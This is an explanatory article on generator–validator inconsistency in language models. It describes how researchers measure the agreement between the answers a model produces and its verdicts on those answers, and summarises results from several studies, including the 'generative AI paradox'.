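# Generator–validator inconsistency: when language models' judgments and outputs disagree

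## Two ways of asking a model the same question

Generator–validator inconsistency is a mismatch between the answers a language model produces and the answers it judges to be correct. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 to the question "what is 7+8?" but answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False?". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, and call the open question a generator query and the true-or-false question a validator query. By extension, a model acts as a generator when someone asks it to produce an answer, and as a validator when someone shows it an answer and asks whether it is correct or suitable. A generator–validator gap is any measured mismatch between the model's answers in these two roles.

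The mismatch matters in practice because much software now relies on models to check their own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, give the examples of a coding agent that writes a patch and then reviews it, and a medical assistant that checks whether its advice included the right safety warnings. If the model applies different standards when writing and reviewing, the review's result is hard to interpret, because the validator may flag a sound answer or accept a flawed one.

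### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. To write an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, and so on until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y, given a prompt x, is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

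p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score answers ranging from single words to short Python programs this way in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*.

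This arithmetic affects any comparison between answers and verdicts in two ways. No factor can exceed 1, so a longer answer tends to have a lower probability than a short one, whatever its merit. And the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so a higher probability for one correct answer leaves less for the others. Rodriguez and colleagues use the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", which has seven correct answers. A generator is unlikely to give helium and oganesson the same probability, although both are correct. A validator judges one candidate at a time, so it can answer "Yes" to all seven with a probability near 1.

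The text a model produces also depends on decoding, the rule that turns next-token probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1, so sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

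A model's "answer" is often one draw from a distribution. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, greedy decoding always gets the question right, while sampling at temperature 1 gets it wrong four times in ten, even though the model is the same. Studies differ in how they decode. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled answers at temperature 1. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked for each judgment nine times, once with greedy decoding and eight times at temperature 0.7, and dropped the cases where the greedy judgment disagreed with the majority of the samples.

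### How the same model judges an answer

A researcher can turn a generator into a validator by giving the same model a second prompt that contains the candidate answer and asks a question with only a few permitted replies. In one prompt used by Li and colleagues, the model receives the subtraction 89541 − 9374 and the proposed result 80167, and must complete the line "The computation is (True/False)". In a multiple-choice prompt, it receives the quiz question "What is Bruce Willis' real first name?" with the options John and Walter, and must reply A or B.

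The verdict is a next-token prediction, so a researcher can record its probability as well as the word. Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer and then recorded P(True), the probability the models gave to that answer being correct. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, added up the probabilities of the various spellings of "yes", did the same for "no", and took the logarithm of the ratio of the first total to the second. The result, called the log-odds, is zero when both verdicts are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely. Probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no" give log-odds of about 2.2.

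When the two queries are separate calls, the validator prompt contains the model's answer as ordinary text. Kadavath and colleagues noted that the models in their set-up could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens a third party had supplied. A validator query can therefore use the same wording to present the model's own answer, another model's answer or one that a researcher made up.

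Generating an answer and validating one are very different tasks. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, illustrate this with the questions "What is the capital of France?" and "Is Paris the capital of France?". The generator has to find "Paris" among all the strings it could write. The validator is given "Paris" and chooses between yes and no, so random guessing is right half the time.

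A model can reject an answer that it would generate itself, or accept one that it is unlikely to generate. Rodriguez and colleagues found both kinds of disagreement in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Its most likely continuation of "Complete the sentence: Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it generated "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. When asked whether poodles are mammals, it gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No", but it gave "mammal" a comparatively low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". The poodle case seems to be weaker evidence of inconsistency, because "dog" is a more natural continuation and lowers the probability of "mammal".

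### Inconsistency and accuracy gaps

Researchers use the word "gap" for two things that are easy to confuse. The first is inconsistency, when a model's outputs contradict each other. For example, a model might answer 15 when asked for 7+8, then judge 15 to be wrong. You can detect this without knowing what 7+8 is, because you only have to compare the two outputs. The second is an accuracy gap, the difference between how often a model produces right answers and how often it judges answers correctly. Measuring it requires a set of questions and an answer key.

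Papers use "generation-verification gap" to mean different things. Davidson and colleagues use it for a difference in accuracy. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the improvement in performance from filtering or reweighting a model's answers according to its own verdicts. By the second definition, a model with no useful judgment would have no gap, however good its answers were.

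When a model judges its own answers, each question falls into one of four cells. Each cell's letter stands for its share of the questions.

| | Validator accepts the answer | Validator rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Consistent; answer and verdict both correct (a) | Inconsistent; the verdict is wrong (b) |
| **Answer is wrong** | Consistent; answer and verdict both wrong (c) | Inconsistent; the verdict is correct (d) |

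ChatGPT's replies about 7+8 belong in cell b. Consistency, the agreement between answers and verdicts, is a + c. The generator's accuracy is a + b, and the validator's is a + d. The difference between them is b − d, while the total inconsistency is b + d. So on a model's own answers, the accuracy gap can't exceed the inconsistency, but it can be much smaller.

Two models can contradict themselves equally often even when only one of them judges answers more accurately than it produces them. For example, suppose two models each answer 100 questions and then judge their own answers. The first gives 80 right answers, accepting 60 of them and rejecting 20, and it rejects all 20 of its wrong answers. It contradicts itself 40 times, but it gives 80 right answers and 80 right verdicts. The second gives 40 right answers and accepts them all, then rejects 40 of its wrong answers and accepts the other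 20. It also contradicts itself 40 times, but it gives 80 right verdicts and only 40 right answers.

Because of cell c, consistency is no substitute for accuracy. A model that answers 16 to "what is 7+8?" and then confirms that 7+8=16 is consistent. If it does this on every question, its consistency is 100% and its generator and validator accuracies are both zero. A validator that accepts everything will also agree with any generator, good or bad. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) define self-consistency generally as a relation between several outputs of a model, so it can often be checked without an external source of truth. For that reason, they would train for consistency together with a separate accuracy objective, which keeps the model from settling on trivial solutions.

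In practice, some models are also both consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested the consistency of ten frontier models without using correctness labels for what the models generated. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right option, then answers the rewritten question. They compared the resulting scores with a catalogue of physician-confirmed medical errors. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of these errors, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict errors on that concept. Observational data from ten models cannot show that consistency causes mistakes, but they do show that a high consistency score does not guarantee correctness.

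*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes a simpler case from machine vision. Four models read eye charts of identical symbols, so a reliable reader should report one direction for the whole chart. In their fast modes, the models did so on 96 to 100% of trials. Gemini in its fast mode was the least accurate configuration, but it would have passed a consistency check. This test compares repeated readings with each other and involves no verdicts, but it separates reliability from correctness in the same way.

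Accuracy gaps need careful interpretation because a validator's accuracy depends on the candidates it sees. Davidson and colleagues point out that rejecting "The capital of France is Banana" is much easier than rejecting "The capital of France is London". Accuracy also depends on the proportion of correct candidates. If nine in ten are right, a validator that always answers "yes" scores 90%, so Davidson and colleagues subtract the score a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. When researchers supply the candidates themselves, the validator is judging answers that the generator may never have written, so the arithmetic of the four cells no longer links accuracy to consistency.

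### Gaps in both directions and three candidate explanations

A model can perform better in either role, depending on the task. Li and colleagues found gaps in opposite directions within Alpaca-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. In plan arithmetic, the generator had to change exactly one number in an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 so that the left-hand side equaled a new target, for example 52 (replacing the 4 with a 1 works). The validator had to judge whether a proposed equation was true. The model scored 97.0% as a validator and 44.1% as a generator. In style transfer, the generator rewrote a sentence to make it, say, more humorous, and the validator picked the more humorous of two sentences. The model scored 75.4% as a validator and 89.2% as a generator on this task.

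The arithmetic result is more reliable than the style transfer result because both of its scores count correct answers, and the validator's better odds when guessing can't explain a difference of more than 50 points. In style transfer, GPT-4 graded the rewrites, while the validator's score was the percentage of correct choices, so the two scores measure different things. Later work has nonetheless found support for each direction. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, whereas Davidson and colleagues found that models trained on new facts learned to verify them before they could produce them.

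There are three possible explanations for such gaps. One is that producing and judging may be separate abilities, which a model can acquire at different times and to different degrees. Davidson and colleagues compare this to human memory. According to some psychological theories, recalling a name and recognising it in a list rely on partly different mechanisms.

The gap may instead be an artifact of the wording of the two queries, random sampling or the rarity of a phrase. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, so a good validator should accept both even though a generator will produce the more common one more often.

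The model may instead hold a judgment that does not govern its output. Reblitz-Richardson, who studies moral choices, distinguishes between a model that takes an action it can identify as wrong and one that cannot identify the action as wrong.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction in how models reason about other people's beliefs. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when a prompt calls for it, or it may represent the beliefs without using them to choose its actions. A single exchange like the one about 7+8 cannot distinguish between such explanations, because a weak ability to check sums, an unlucky wording or random sample, and a verdict with no influence on the answer would all produce the same two replies.

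## How agreement between answers and verdicts is measured

Researchers measure the rate of agreement by giving a model many pairs of queries and deciding which pairs count as agreement. That decision can matter as much as the choice of model. When Li and colleagues tested Alpaca-30B on trivia questions, its verdicts matched its answers 79.9% of the time if the validator query offered two answers to choose from, but 51.3% of the time if the query presented one answer to mark true or false.

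### Verdicts on the model's own answers

Li and colleagues used one template for the generator queries of each task and another for the validator queries. They coded the verdict, v, as 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The simplest consistency score for one question is

c = 1 if v = 1, otherwise c = 0

The average of c over all questions is the share of the model's own answers that it accepts. A validator that replies "yes" to everything scores 100% on this naive measure.

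The repair is a coin toss, r, which comes out as 1 or −1 with equal probability. In some tasks the toss decides whether the generator query requests a right answer (r = 1) or a wrong one (r = −1). In others the validator query offers two options, A and B, and the toss decides whether the option that a consistent model should choose is A (r = 1) or B (r = −1). The verdict v is then 1 for a choice of A and −1 for a choice of B. Either way, the score becomes

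c = 1 if v = r, otherwise c = 0

A validator that always says "yes", or always picks A, now matches the coin toss about half the time and scores about 50%.

Li and colleagues asked the model for both right and wrong answers in three tasks. The arithmetic problems were additions and subtractions of numbers with up to five digits. In plan arithmetic, the model had to change one number in an equation to reach a new total. For harmful questions, such as how to accelerate global warming, the model wrote either a harmless or a harmful reply and then judged whether the reply was harmful.

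They shuffled the options in the other three tasks. For trivia, the model wrote one correct and one misleading answer, then had to pick the correct one. For style transfer, it rewrote a sentence, then chose whether the original or the rewrite fitted the style better. For prompt prioritization, it received a persona and a task that could conflict with it, such as an advocate for gun control who has to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The model was supposed to stay in character, and then it chose which of two personas was more likely to have written the text.

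| Consistency, % | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritization | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Trivia | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

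These scores date from June 2023 and describe models that are long out of date. They are the same in the first version of the paper by Li and colleagues (October 2023) and the final version (ICLR 2024). The averages for the three OpenAI models cover five tasks, because on harmful questions the GPT models gave every input the same stock reply.

Guessing gives 50%, so GPT-4's 52.0% on prompt prioritization was barely better than chance, and Alpaca-30B was at or near chance on four of the six tasks. GPT-3.5's lead over GPT-4 depends on prompt prioritization, where GPT-3.5 often declined the task in a sentence that named its own persona, making the persona very easy to identify. Without that task, GPT-4 averages 81.8% and the other two OpenAI models about 79%. The task is also somewhat noisy. Li and colleagues inspected 40 examples in which persona and task were meant to conflict, and found that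 a text could reasonably satisfy both in 22.5% of them.

A more general problem is that the score doesn't show which role failed. In one plan arithmetic example, Alpaca-30B proposed 4×7 + 3×11, which equals 61, and then correctly rejected the claim that it equals 52. This pair counts as inconsistent if the generator was asked for an expression equal to 52, but as consistent if it was asked for one that does not equal 52. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score even when the validator correctly rejects it.

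In plan arithmetic, the generator's weakness seems to account for nearly all of the inconsistency. When Alpaca-30B could write out its working, its consistency was 71.2%, and its accuracy, as given earlier, was 44.1% as a generator and 97.0% as a validator. Suppose it always wrote a wrong expression when asked for one, and 3% of its verdicts were wrong whatever it was judging. It would then agree with itself in 0.441 × 0.97 + 0.559 × 0.03 ≈ 44% of cases when asked for a right answer, and in 97% when asked for a wrong one. The average is 71%, almost exactly the measured figure. The calculation is rough, since Li and colleagues measured the validator's accuracy on a separate set of expressions, but a weak generator is enough to produce the score even if the model generates and validates by the same standard of correctness.

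Alpaca-30B's trivia answers were the same for both formats, and its verdicts were about equally accurate (65.4% with two options and 66.1% with true or false), but its consistency differed by almost 29 points. A validator that favors one verdict may still be able to tell which of two answers is better, so the two formats probably test different things. A consistency score from one format therefore can't be used as a substitute for a score from the other.

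### Correlation across all candidate answers

A check of the model's own answers also leaves out every answer that the model did not write. Models often have to judge text from elsewhere, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out in their paper on RankAlign, so they wanted a measure that covers unlikely answers as well as likely ones. They replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a comparison of two log-odds for each pair of a question and a candidate answer:

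l_G = log( p / (1 − p) )

l_V = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

Here p is the probability the generator gives to the candidate's first token, which the researchers found informative enough in most cases. The second formula is the validator log-odds introduced earlier. If the generator gives "mammal" a probability of 0.02, for example, l_G is about −3.9.

The consistency measure is the Pearson correlation between the two quantities. With m_G and m_V for their averages, it is

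ρ = Σ (l_G − m_G)(l_V − m_V) / √( Σ (l_G − m_G)² × Σ (l_V − m_V)² )

The sums run over all the pairs in a dataset, usually including wrong candidates. The correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

A check of only the generator's top answer would catch the olive case, because the validator rejected the generator's most likely answer. In the poodle case, the pair with "mammal" ranked only 554th among all the examples by the generator's score. The correlation includes this pair, but a check of the top answer would miss the mismatch unless "mammal" happened to come first.

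Rodriguez and colleagues measured the correlation on four tasks before doing any training. In the category task, the model completes sentences like the one about poodles. In word substitution, it has to find a synonym that fits the context. In the other two tasks, it predicts the last word of a passage or answers trivia questions, and these datasets contain only right answers.

| Correlation before training | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B |
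|---|---|---|
| Categories, all candidates | 0.764 | 0.785 |
| Categories, right candidates only | 0.548 | 0.557 |
| Categories, wrong candidates only | 0.451 | 0.441 |
| Word substitution, all candidates | 0.584 | 0.538 |
| Word substitution, right candidates only | 0.328 | 0.270 |
| Word substitution, wrong candidates only | 0.365 | 0.325 |
| Last word of a passage, right candidates only | 0.061 | 0.093 |
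| Trivia, right candidates only | 0.194 | 0.130 |

The correlations for all candidates are higher partly because the generator and the validator can both distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If both give right answers high scores and wrong answers low scores, the points form two clusters, and the overall correlation is strong even if the scores are unrelated within each cluster. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also report results for right and wrong answers separately. Within each group, a model's confidence in a verdict is only loosely related to its generation probabilities.

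Whether the validator's scores should follow the generator's probabilities more closely is debatable. Rodriguez and colleagues start from a model that is unsure and spreads its probability over several answers, so a validator that confidently accepts one of them seems inconsistent with the generator. But when a question has several correct answers, as with the noble gases, the correlation across those answers can be low even if neither the generator nor the validator has made an error. Gemma-2-2B accepted 90.8% of the correct last words, although its correlation on that task was only 0.061. Some of the mismatch also comes from how common each word is, which later work corrects for.

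The correlation has a limitation too, because it doesn't change when every validator score shifts by the same amount. Suppose three candidates have generator log-odds of −1, −3 and −5 and validator log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.5. Subtracting 3 from each validator score takes the model from favouring "yes" for all three to rejecting all three, but the correlation stays the same. Something like this happened when Rodriguez and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to raise its correlation on trivia. The correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.654, while the share of correct answers the model accepted fell from 64.3% to zero.

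The two measures can therefore diverge for the same model. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B had a slightly higher correlation than Gemma-2-2B on the category task, but it accepted only 5.0% of its own top answers, compared with 92.7% for Gemma. The form of Llama's answers may partly explain its low acceptance rate, since on trivia it accepted all of the dataset's correct answers but only 3.3% of its own. After Gemma-2-2B was fine-tuned on examples where its two roles agreed, its acceptance of its own top answers in word substitution rose from 41.5% to 93.4%, while the correlation fell slightly, from 0.584 to 0.550.

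### Twelve tests and a correction for guessing

Calculating log-odds requires access to a model's token probabilities, and Rodriguez and colleagues worked with small open models. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Mancoridis and Hitzig returned to plain verdicts and tested ten much larger commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

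The procedure starts with a question from one of five benchmarks, which cover general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. The model names the concept the question depends on, in at most three words. It then writes something meant to have a particular property and judges whether its own text has that property. The full set has 12 tests, 491 concepts and 3,951 test results.

Two of the tests use multiple-choice questions. One is the "none of the above" test described earlier. In the other, the model rewrites a question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct. For example, if the options are London, Paris, Madrid and Berlin, the model can replace "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of England?". In both tests, the result counts as consistent if the model then picks the intended option. The other ten tests end in a yes-or-no verdict.

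Guessing succeeds more often in some of these tests than in others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the scores for chance. If C is the observed rate of agreement and p is the rate that guessing would give, the corrected score is

(C − p) / (1 − p)

The corrected score is (agreement − p) / (1 − p), where p is the agreement rate expected from guessing. It is 0 for guessing, 1 for perfect agreement and negative for anything worse than guessing. The value of p is 1/2 for the yes-or-no tests, 1/5 for "none of the above" and 1/4 for the other multiple-choice test. The same formula makes the older scores easier to interpret. GPT-4's 62.0% on plan arithmetic, where the chance rate is 50%, becomes (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.24. Its 52.0% on prompt prioritization becomes 0.04, and its average of 75.8% becomes 0.52. In a test with five options, 62% would give a score of 0.53.

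These are the average corrected scores of the ten models on the yes-or-no tests:

| What the model writes | What it should then confirm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer with sound reasoning | Both are correct | 0.66 |
| A right answer with flawed reasoning | Only the answer is correct | 0.58 |
| A wrong answer with flawed reasoning | Both are wrong | 0.79 |
| A right answer with a key step missing | The reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |
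| A valid example of the concept | The example is valid | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | The example is invalid | 0.67 |
| An example and attributes that it has | It has all of them | 0.78 |
| An example and attributes, at least one of them false | It lacks at least one | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | All are valid | 0.60 |
| A list of properties of the concept | The concept reliably has them | 0.77 |

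Models differed widely on individual tests. GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 at recognising its own flawed reasoning behind a right answer, while GPT-5 scored −0.05, which is indistinguishable from guessing given the standard error of 0.16. Other scores were too far below chance to come from random verdicts. Mistral Large confirmed only 28% of its own invalid examples as invalid, a corrected score of −0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its own incomplete reasoning only 23% of the time, or −0.54 after correction. On these two tests, the models systematically judged that their text lacked the property they had just tried to give it.

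As in plan arithmetic, it isn't always clear whether the generator or the validator is at fault. In one example, GPT-5 was asked to explain the diagnosis of a knee disorder in a 13-year-old girl while leaving out a key step. It omitted the X-ray finding but listed the other symptoms that fit the diagnosis, then denied that the explanation was incomplete. The validator may have missed the omission, or the explanation may have been good enough without the X-ray finding. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether the models followed formatting instructions, and a manual review of 20 outputs found no violations, but that check did not cover whether the text had the requested property.

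Chance correction also protects less against a bias toward "yes" than the coin toss that Li and colleagues used. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the verdict that counts as consistent, so a model that always replied "yes" would score 100%, and still a perfect 1 after correction. The design offers some protection against a model that approves of everything it reads, because "yes" means that something is wrong with the text in half of these tests, but it doesn't protect against a preference for the word "yes" itself. The score for incomplete reasoning is below zero, which shows that no such preference dominates, but a milder one could still raise some models' scores. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to answer "yes".

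Random variation looks like a smaller concern. The researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of the runs matched the most common result for their test. (With five runs and two possible results, this figure can't be lower than 60%.) Selection may matter more, because the models were scored on somewhat different sets of questions. The researchers excluded questions for which a model named no usable concept or answered the original multiple-choice question incorrectly, as well as tests in which it refused to cooperate. For example, GPT-5.2 refused to write a deliberately wrong explanation of how often a 56-year-old should exercise.

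### Consistency and medical mistakes

For their comparison with medical errors, Mancoridis and Hitzig used MedMistakes-Validated, a 2025 dataset by Proniakin and colleagues. It contains 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI models made in simulated medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and wonders whether it is anxiety. The model concentrates on anxiety and delays the urgent safety instructions. The dataset records which models repeat each mistake in the same situation, and tags each mistake with medical concepts such as "triage" or "hypertension".

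For each model, the researchers calculated its vulnerability on each of 49 concepts, which is the weighted share of that concept's mistakes that the model repeated. A mistake tagged with k concepts counts as 1/k of a mistake under each, so its weights add up to one. Suppose a concept has three mistakes, with one, two and three tags, and the model repeats the first and third. Its vulnerability on that concept is (1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 0.73.

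They related this vulnerability, Y, to the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept, A, and its chance-corrected consistency on the concept, C, averaged over the 12 tests:

log-odds of Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

The estimate of β₂, from 440 model–concept pairs, was 1.116. At equal exam accuracy, the odds of repeating a mistake were therefore about 12% higher for each 0.1 increase in consistency. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer mistakes.

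The strength of the evidence depends on which results the analysis treats as related. The 440 pairs come from only ten models, and results from the same model are likely to be similar. If the analysis allows for similarity only among results for the same concept, the p-value is below one in a million. If it also allows for similarity within each model (two-way clustering), the standard error more than doubles and the p-value rises to 0.036. This is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but ten models are few for this method.

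The link disappears within individual models: when Mancoridis and Hitzig gave every model its own baseline, so that the analysis compared a model's more consistent concepts with its less consistent ones, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). If consistency itself led to mistakes, we would expect some sign of the link within models. Its absence makes it more likely that some other difference between the models drives both consistency and mistakes. However, the within-model estimates are noisy, because the vulnerability figure for 63% of the pairs is based on the equivalent of two mistakes or fewer.

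Much of the association depends on one test, on incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant under two-way clustering (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel between this test and the medical mistakes, many of which are omissions. But the direction of the association is puzzling. A model scores well on this test by noticing that something is missing, so one would expect it to leave out less. Weaker models may write reasoning with more obvious gaps, which are easier to spot afterwards, and also leave more out of their medical advice. Exam accuracy, which averaged 90%, may be too coarse to adjust for this difference in ability.

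A tendency to say "yes" could have a similar effect. A model with this tendency might more often confirm its own earlier text and more often agree with a patient who suspects that chest tightness is only anxiety.

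## When models produce better than they judge: the generative AI paradox

A low agreement score doesn't show whether a model is worse at generating or at judging. In October 2023, Peter West and colleagues proposed in *The Generative AI Paradox* that judging is the weaker role by human standards. The paper argues that a model trained to reproduce expert text can learn to write such text without understanding it equally well. People, by contrast, nearly always have to understand a subject before they can do expert work in it.

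### A comparison with people

The hypothesis for a task t is

g(human, t) = g(m_g, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(m_u, t) > ε

Here g measures generation and u measures understanding. The model that generates is m_g, and the model that has to show understanding is m_u. The hypothesis holds if we would expect the understanding of a person who generates as well as the model to exceed the model's by more than a margin ε. West and colleagues want ε to be "reasonably large" but give no value.

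The formula compares a model's judging score with that of people who write equally well, not with the model's own writing score. Suppose a model writes acceptable answers 70% of the time and picks the right answer from a list 80% of the time, while people who write equally well pick the right answer 95% of the time. With a margin of 10 points, this model fits the hypothesis, even though it scores higher on judging than on writing.

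West and colleagues suggest that the paradox arises because training directly rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only when it helps the model do so. They add that developers may favor generation because people find it harder and therefore value it more. They did not test either suggestion.

### Choosing the right answer from a list

West and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same tasks in two ways, by answering freely and by choosing from a list of options. They call this selective evaluation. The tasks came from 13 datasets on commonsense reasoning, inference, dialogue, summarization and reading comprehension, with 500 examples per task. Crowdworkers judged whether each free answer was acceptable. For the human scores, crowdworkers rated the datasets' human-written correct answers and took the multiple-choice tests themselves.

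On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model scored above people at generation but below them at choosing. Both models did so on seven of them. The tests ran from July to September 2023, on models that are now several generations old.

The human side of the comparison is weaker than the formula requires because different people wrote the datasets' answers and took the multiple-choice tests, so nobody was measured on both. The written answers also put people at a disadvantage. In one example, the question is why Austin goes to a bar for a drink after a rough day at work. GPT-4 wrote a full sentence about relaxing and escaping from stress, while the human answer was "Settle down", a fragment from a list of options. Someone given the open question would probably have written more, so the human generation scores may be too low.

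The two forms of the task are also scored differently. A free answer counts as correct if crowdworkers find it acceptable, but a selected answer must match the dataset's key. A model can therefore lose points for selecting a defensible answer, even though it would get credit for writing one.

On XSUM, a dataset of news summaries, GPT-4 always chose the right summary when the wrong options were summaries of other articles, but it did so only 19% of the time when the wrong options were hard. West and colleagues made the hard options by replacing up to two names or other entities in the source text with others of the same type, then having GPT-4 write summaries of the altered text. People's accuracy stayed high with both kinds of options.

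Guessing among one right and three wrong options would score 25%, so GPT-4's 19% becomes −0.08 after correcting for chance. If the test used all 500 examples, a score this far below chance is unlikely to be bad luck. Something seems to have drawn GPT-4 toward the wrong summaries, possibly their style, because GPT-4 had written them and a person had written the right one. In a separate comparison, crowdworkers often preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones, citing elegance and length among their reasons. So the 19% shows that GPT-4 was easy to mislead in a way that people were not, but it is a poor estimate of how well GPT-4 judged summaries in general.

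### Separate systems for making and judging images

West and colleagues ran similar tests on images, but used separate systems to generate and judge them. Midjourney produced the pictures. CLIP and OpenCLIP, which score how well an image matches a text, had to choose the better match from two pictures.

| Accuracy, % | COCO (everyday scenes) | PaintSkill (objects, counts, positions) | T2ICompBench (complex compositions) | DrawBench (unusual prompts) |
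|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney, generating | 85.0 | 80.4 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| Best model, judging | 87.5 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 |
| People, judging | 92.9 | 99.3 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

The best judge outscored the generator on every dataset, but these results still count in favor of the hypothesis because people judged better than the models. However, guessing gives 50% in the judging test, so correcting for chance lowers the best judges' scores to between 0.69 and 0.76. That is below Midjourney's success rate on the first two datasets and above it on the others. Midjourney also had the advantage of making four pictures per prompt and needing only one good one. West and colleagues did not ask people to draw anything and instead assumed that an average person could not match Midjourney's quality.

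The first version of the paper stated the hypothesis for a single "model". The final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, uses separate symbols for the generating model and the judging model. West and colleagues chose specialised judges because image generators were worse at understanding pictures. This makes the hypothesis harder to confirm, because people are compared with the strongest available judges. But a shortfall in CLIP shows only that image generation was further advanced than image recognition, relative to human performance, and not that Midjourney makes pictures it doesn't understand.

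Later work tested single systems that handle both understanding and generation. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) used questions that a model can answer with either an image or text, and found a persistent gap between the two abilities across nine models. A single system may still keep the roles partly separate. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), many of these models process images through one component for understanding and another for generation, because understanding depends on broad meaning while generation needs fine visual detail.

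*GuessBench* (2025) found a gap in the direction the paradox predicts. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had to generate pictures of 100 words or phrases as constructions in the video game Minecraft. It succeeded 80% of the time, but it identified only 40% of the benchmark's own constructions. The two tasks are not exact inverses, because a generator can depict "castle" in the most obvious way, whereas a guesser has to interpret whatever someone else built.

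### Questions about a model's own text

In interrogative evaluation, a model writes a text and then answers questions about it. On XSUM, the model wrote an article to fit a given summary, then picked the best summary of that article. On a dialogue dataset, it wrote the conversation leading up to a given line, then picked the best next line. West and colleagues kept only the texts that people had judged correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered the questions incorrectly, and people who read the models' texts answered more accurately. The paper presents these scores only as a bar chart.

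Testing the hypothesis also requires people to write such texts and then answer questions about them. West and colleagues assumed that people would do this almost perfectly and did not test it, because collecting the texts would have been complicated. The assumption seems safe for the plot of one's own short story, though research on human comprehension and production suggests caution about a general rule. The experiment showed that people answered questions about GPT-4's text better than GPT-4 did. A model that receives its earlier answer as ordinary text is being tested on reading comprehension, so its errors may have nothing to do with who wrote the passage.

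West and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a few questions that they picked because GPT-4 failed them. In one of GPT-4's stories, three friends find treasure and report it to the town authorities. When asked whom a reader would expect the friends to tell, GPT-4 named the authorities, but it clearly contradicted this when it named their decision to tell the authorities as the most surprising part of the story. Another example is more debatable. GPT-4 stated that a character named Bob had sketched a house once, which West and colleagues count as an error because the story mentions years of "sketching designs". But the story says all three friends spent those years sketching, and it describes only one sketch by Bob.

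In the image version, Midjourney made pictures for 100 prompts, and the judges answered 1,871 questions about them. People were right 96 to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. The best version of BLIP-2, an open model that answers questions about images, scored 85 to 91%, and Google's Bard scored 56 to 74%. Bard sometimes refused to discuss pictures of people, so its score covers fewer questions.

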